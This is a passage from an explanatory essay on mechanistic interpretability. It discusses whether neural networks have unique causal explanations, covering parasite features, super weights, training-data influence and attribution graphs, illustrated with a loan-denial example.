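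Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks, and fewer than 2 percent of the networks they trained had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, but there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the problem of multiple explanations might disappear at a larger scale. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects this would have to show why.

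Causal tests become much weaker if researchers may look for an algorithm's steps in any combination of a network's internal values, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm then fits any network that can do the task. Their experiments used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then have Kristi give something to someone, so that the right continuation is "Juana". They trained a flexible translation between an algorithm for this task and the internal values of Pythia language models. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing and could not do the task. Such a match must come from the translation and cannot show how the model does the task.

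The same experiments suggest two safeguards. One is to test the translation on names that were not used to train it, where the match was poor. The other is to use simpler translations, which only rotate the coordinates. Their match followed the model's real ability more closely, and for the largest Pythia model in the study, it was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a thought experiment that simple translations can still mislead. A model writes "is" after singular nouns and "are" after plural ones. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the noun is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect any output. A researcher then patches an equal mixture of this neuron and the value that controls the verb.

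For example, suppose the verb value is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, while the new neuron stores −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". Replacing "man" with "woman" changes the neuron by 6. Patching the mixture adds half of that change to the verb value, which rises from −1 to 2. The model now writes "are" after "the man", as if it used gender to choose its verbs. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and they found such features in real language models in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

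The patch changes the verb, but it is not a proper intervention on gender in Woodward's sense because it reaches the verb by a route that bypasses the gender neuron. An engineer would make a similar mistake by raising the income on a loan application and also adding "valued customer". The engineer can see both of those edits, but nobody has labeled the routes inside a model in advance.

Replying to an earlier version of this criticism in 2024, Wu and colleagues argued that an explanation can be useful even if it relies on routes the model doesn't normally use. They pointed out that their method still let researchers predict and control the model's behavior. That is enough for someone who wants to change the model's answers, but not for an applicant who wants to know how the model reached the answer it gave.

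Geiger and his co-authors set a stricter test for whether an internal value represents something. The value must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information in the task, and the value must be capable of being wrong. The gender neuron fails the second condition because the model never uses the information it carries. They also say that the choice of permitted translations should depend on what we want from an explanation, and that generalization and prediction are the best guides. By that standard, an explanation that fails on new names is a poor one.

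The lack of a unique explanation also affects some claims more than others. Two researchers who prefer different circuits out of the 85 may disagree about which algorithm the network uses and which neuron computes each step. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also emphasizes the uncertainty about where in the network each step takes place. But the researchers will get the same output if they change the same neuron in the full network in the same way.

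### A weight that every answer needs

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reports that removing just one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights destroyed the model's ability to write meaningful text. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less damage.

This weight is a poor candidate for the single responsible part that Feng says doesn't exist. The model needs it just as much to approve a loan or write a recipe, so it doesn't explain why the model gave this denial in particular. A better candidate would be a weight, or a small group of weights, that an engineer could change to make the answer "approve" while the model still worked normally. The 1 percent of weights that Arora's group identified comes closer, because the model kept most of its other abilities when the group changed them.

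The weights also have causes, including the texts the model learned from. Researchers define the influence of one text as the change that would result from training the model again without it. If P(deny) would have been 0.54 instead of 0.55, the text raised the probability of this denial by 0.01. Retraining a large model for every text would take far too much computation, so researchers usually estimate the result from gradients, as Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion weights. Backups are a problem here too, because if the training data contain two copies of a text, removing one may change almost nothing, even if removing both would change a great deal. Researchers must also allow for random choices made during training, such as the order of the texts, or they may attribute a chance difference to the missing text.

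### Maps made of causes

Feng's advice to map dependencies fits much of this research well. Anthropic's attribution graphs map dependencies, and Matryoshka rankings do so in a looser sense. A researcher looking for a single neuron that causes a model to deny loans would probably not find one.

But a connection on such a map is a causal claim. The connection between Texas and "Austin" means changing the Texas features would change the answer, and Lindsey's team tested it by singling out those features and changing them. Checking the map therefore required isolating parts of the network, so Feng's advice doesn't fit his claim that the network is indivisible.

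The experiments give less support to the search for a single cause, because which part stands out as the cause depends on the comparison, as it did with the loan. If we ask why Claude answered "Austin" and not "Sacramento", the Texas features are a good answer. If we ask why it named a city and not a governor, the features for naming a capital are a better answer. Once researchers choose a comparison, they can sometimes find one small group of features that accounts for most of the difference, but for many prompts they can't yet.

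Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the internal structure of trained networks contains explanations of their behavior for researchers to discover. A faithful explanation should match the model's computation stage by stage, not just its outputs. But the best explanation also depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it. An engineer who only wants to steer the model can accept a rougher account than one who must guarantee its safety.

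They also note that this kind of research explains the model's probabilities rather than the behavior of the larger system around it, so it would leave out the loan assistant's random draw.

The engineer could truthfully tell the applicant that copying one group of internal values from the higher-income run would have changed the answer to "approve". To say that the model denied the loan because it judged her repayments too high, the engineer would need to show that the same values track repayments in applications not used to find them, and that the model normally uses those values to decide.
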